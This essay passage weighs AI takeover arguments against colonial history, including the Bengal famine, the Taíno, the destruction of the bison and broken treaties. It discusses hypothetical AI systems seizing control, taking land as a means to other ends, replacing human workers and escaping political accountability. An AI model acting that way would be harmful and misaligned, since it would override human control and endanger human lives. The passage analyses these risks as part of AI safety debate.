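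These cases support Christiano's view that conflict between AI systems is a more likely cause of mass death than indifference alone. They also suggest that a system could care about people and still do them great harm during a conflict. Leo Amery, for example, wanted to send more grain to Bengal but could not persuade the War Cabinet. On this point the colonial record clearly strengthens the AI case, provided that several powerful systems exist and come into conflict.

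Some people expect competition to protect against AI doom. Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* introduces a debate with Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who puts that chance at "literally zero". Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he thinks the market will prevent any one system from taking control of the future.

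Rivalry between empires protected some peoples. Menilek II obtained rifles from competing European powers, which helped his army defeat the Italians in 1896. In North America, Native nations could play the British and French against each other while both wanted allies. After France lost its territory there, Sir Jeffrey Amherst cut back Britain's gifts to its Native allies, which helped provoke the uprising of 1763 and the siege of Fort Pitt. Bengal's villagers had no comparable bargaining power, because neither Britain nor Japan needed their support. Competition between AI systems might therefore protect people whose support the systems need, which would weaken the argument about AI for as long as that protection lasts. Narayanan's argument is about one system gaining control, and it does not rule out several systems jointly ruining the land that people live on.

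### Land, labour and tribute

Colonizers usually wanted something from the people or land they colonized, and many of the deaths came from what they did to get it. Mine owners on Hispaniola wanted Taíno workers, the Spanish Crown wanted tribute from Mexican villages, and squatters in Victoria wanted pasture. The AI argument concerns a system that has no use for people themselves, so Hispaniola is a poor precedent. The squatters are a better one because they wanted Aboriginal people's land but had little use for the people.

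Spanish demand for labour and tribute killed Taíno in the gold mines, but it also gave the Crown a reason to preserve villages in Mexico. An AI with its own robots would have no reason to overwork people or to keep them alive as workers. Taken alone, this difference makes the argument about AI neither stronger nor weaker, because it removes both a cause of death and a protection.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are so useful. That may be true of systems that depend on human engineers and power stations. But the Taíno of Hispaniola were extremely useful to the colonists, who replaced them with captives from other islands when they died. An AI that could manufacture its own workers could replace people even more easily. Stock himself considers it plausible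 that within 200 years superintelligent machines could dispose of people easily, and even by accident, much as people destroy a hornets' nest.

Much of the colonial destruction did not depend on a drive to dominate, so it is relevant to AI even if, as a common objection holds, AI has no desire for territory. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that evolution gave humans their drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive by itself. This may be right about the psychology of conquerors, but squatters took land because sheep need grass and British mills paid for wool, and the English and German tanners who bought bison hides were not trying to acquire the Great Plains.

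An AI could therefore take land as a means to some other end, without wanting land for its own sake. The objection does somewhat weaken the assumption that an AI would keep expanding. A squatter could always sell more wool, whereas a system with a limited task might stop when it had finished. Colonial history can't show which kind of goal AI systems will have, so the objection does little to change the strength of the argument about AI.

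### Did trade protect Native Americans?

Economists' hopes for peaceful trade between people and AI have led to a dispute about how much Europeans traded with Native Americans in North America. Some writers on AI risk claim that Europeans traded little and mostly took what they wanted. Critics call this wildly mistaken. The fur and deerskin trades reached across much of the continent, Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency, and colonists bought large areas of land from Native nations. Defenders of the claim reply that this trade was still minor compared with the theft.

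The critics are right that trade was extensive, but it protected people only sometimes. The Hudson's Bay Company needed Cree hunters, and its traders helped to vaccinate them in 1837. That same year, a steamboat supplying fur-trading posts carried smallpox up the Missouri. Trade could also be a way of getting land. In 1803 President Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading houses, because they would then sell land to pay what they owed.

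The bison trade offers a more direct comparison with AI. Before 1871, merchants depended on Plains people for robes, which Native women tanned by hand. After industrial tanners found a way to turn raw hides into leather, merchants could buy from American hide hunters instead, even though the Plains nations still had goods to sell. The hunters soon destroyed the herds. Nate Soares objects to relying on trade because a sufficiently capable AI could replace its trading partners, as the merchants did here with the help of new technology.

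The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger one will do better by trading than by robbing or killing the weaker. Defenders of trade reply that something other than a difference in power usually prevents trade. People can't bargain with mosquitoes, for instance, because mosquitoes can't understand or keep a bargain. If they could, supplying them with stored animal blood might be cheaper than trying to exterminate them.

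People and AI systems can communicate, so a lack of understanding need not prevent a bargain between them. Colonists and Native Americans could communicate too, and the United States signed hundreds of treaties, but there was often no way to make the stronger party keep its promises. For example, the United States promised in treaties to protect hunting on the plains but did not keep the hide hunters out. The history of trade makes the argument about AI weaker while AI systems still depend on people, and stronger once they no longer do.

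### Air, water and food

Colonizers needed the same air and water as the people they ruled and ate many of the same crops, so there was a limit to how much damage they could do without harming themselves. When measles struck Fiji, the colonists at Levuka ran short of fresh food. Rinderpest became an urgent problem for colonial governments once it threatened settlers' cattle.

Machines need no food and can work in air that would poison people, so an AI would lack a restraint that affected every colonial government to some degree. This difference strengthens the argument about AI, but it also means that none of the colonial cases provides direct evidence of what happens when a dominant power does not need a living environment.

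The closest evidence comes from foods that Indigenous people needed and colonizers did not. Americans could eat beef instead of bison, and squatters in Australia did not live on murnong, so neither group went hungry when those foods disappeared from much of the land. Settlers did not destroy the water supply as completely as these foods, because they and their animals had to drink. However, nobody in either place was trying to feed the local people, whereas an AI with some concern for humans might set aside land for them.

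### What the actors could foresee

The sailors and soldiers who took smallpox to the Americas did not know how it spread or that whole populations there had never been exposed to it. A very capable AI would probably foresee the effects of its actions. The epidemics in the Americas caused the largest death toll in this history, but they are poor evidence of how an AI would behave, because most of the deaths resulted from ignorance at first and later from diseases that nobody could control. This weakens the most familiar form of the argument about AI, which relies on the conquest of the Americas.

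The better precedents are Madras in 1877 and Bengal by September 1943, where officials knew that people were dying and did too little. The deaths numbered in the millions rather than the tens of millions, and neither case shows complete indifference, because in both places the government was also feeding large numbers of people.

Foresight prevents harm only if the actor has some reason to prevent it, which an AI indifferent to people would lack. An AI that cared slightly about people could spot a danger early, when prevention was easiest, as the Cape government failed to do with rinderpest. Less capable systems might also cause accidents they had not foreseen. The officers of HMS Dido were experienced and had a surgeon on board, but they still treated measles as a children's disease.

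### Conscience and politics

Critics sometimes changed what colonial governments did. After Antonio de Montesinos preached against the treatment of the Taíno in 1511, the Spanish Crown issued laws to regulate their labour. In 1542 it banned the enslavement of Indians and tried to phase out the encomienda. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the new laws, and the Crown withdrew some of them. In India, the famine deaths of 1876–78 led to the Famine Codes, under which millions of people received relief in later famines.

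An AI that had taken control would not have to answer to voters, newspapers or a public inquiry. If it was also indifferent to people, sermons and reports would not change its behavior. Such a system would be more dangerous than the colonial governments, and to that extent the difference strengthens the argument about AI.

But the colonial record shows that powerful people can come to care more about those they rule, even when the weaker side cannot force them to. Some people hope AI systems will also come to care about people, because developers train language models on human writing and the models often respond with apparent empathy. Others answer that a chatbot's kind words are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. If AI systems acquire real concern for people from their training, the argument for expecting mass death becomes weaker. The colonial cases can't show whether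 they will, and they suggest that even real concern may not be enough, since Lytton's government included officials who wanted to save lives.

Reform in the colonies also took time. When the Crown issued its first labour laws for Hispaniola in 1512, most of the Taíno were already dead. Fiji's quarantine worked in 1893 because officials had learned from the epidemic of 1875, and the Famine Codes drew on mistakes made in Madras. These improvements required survivors and a government that people could still influence. An AI takeover might leave neither, in which case people would have to take precautions beforehand.
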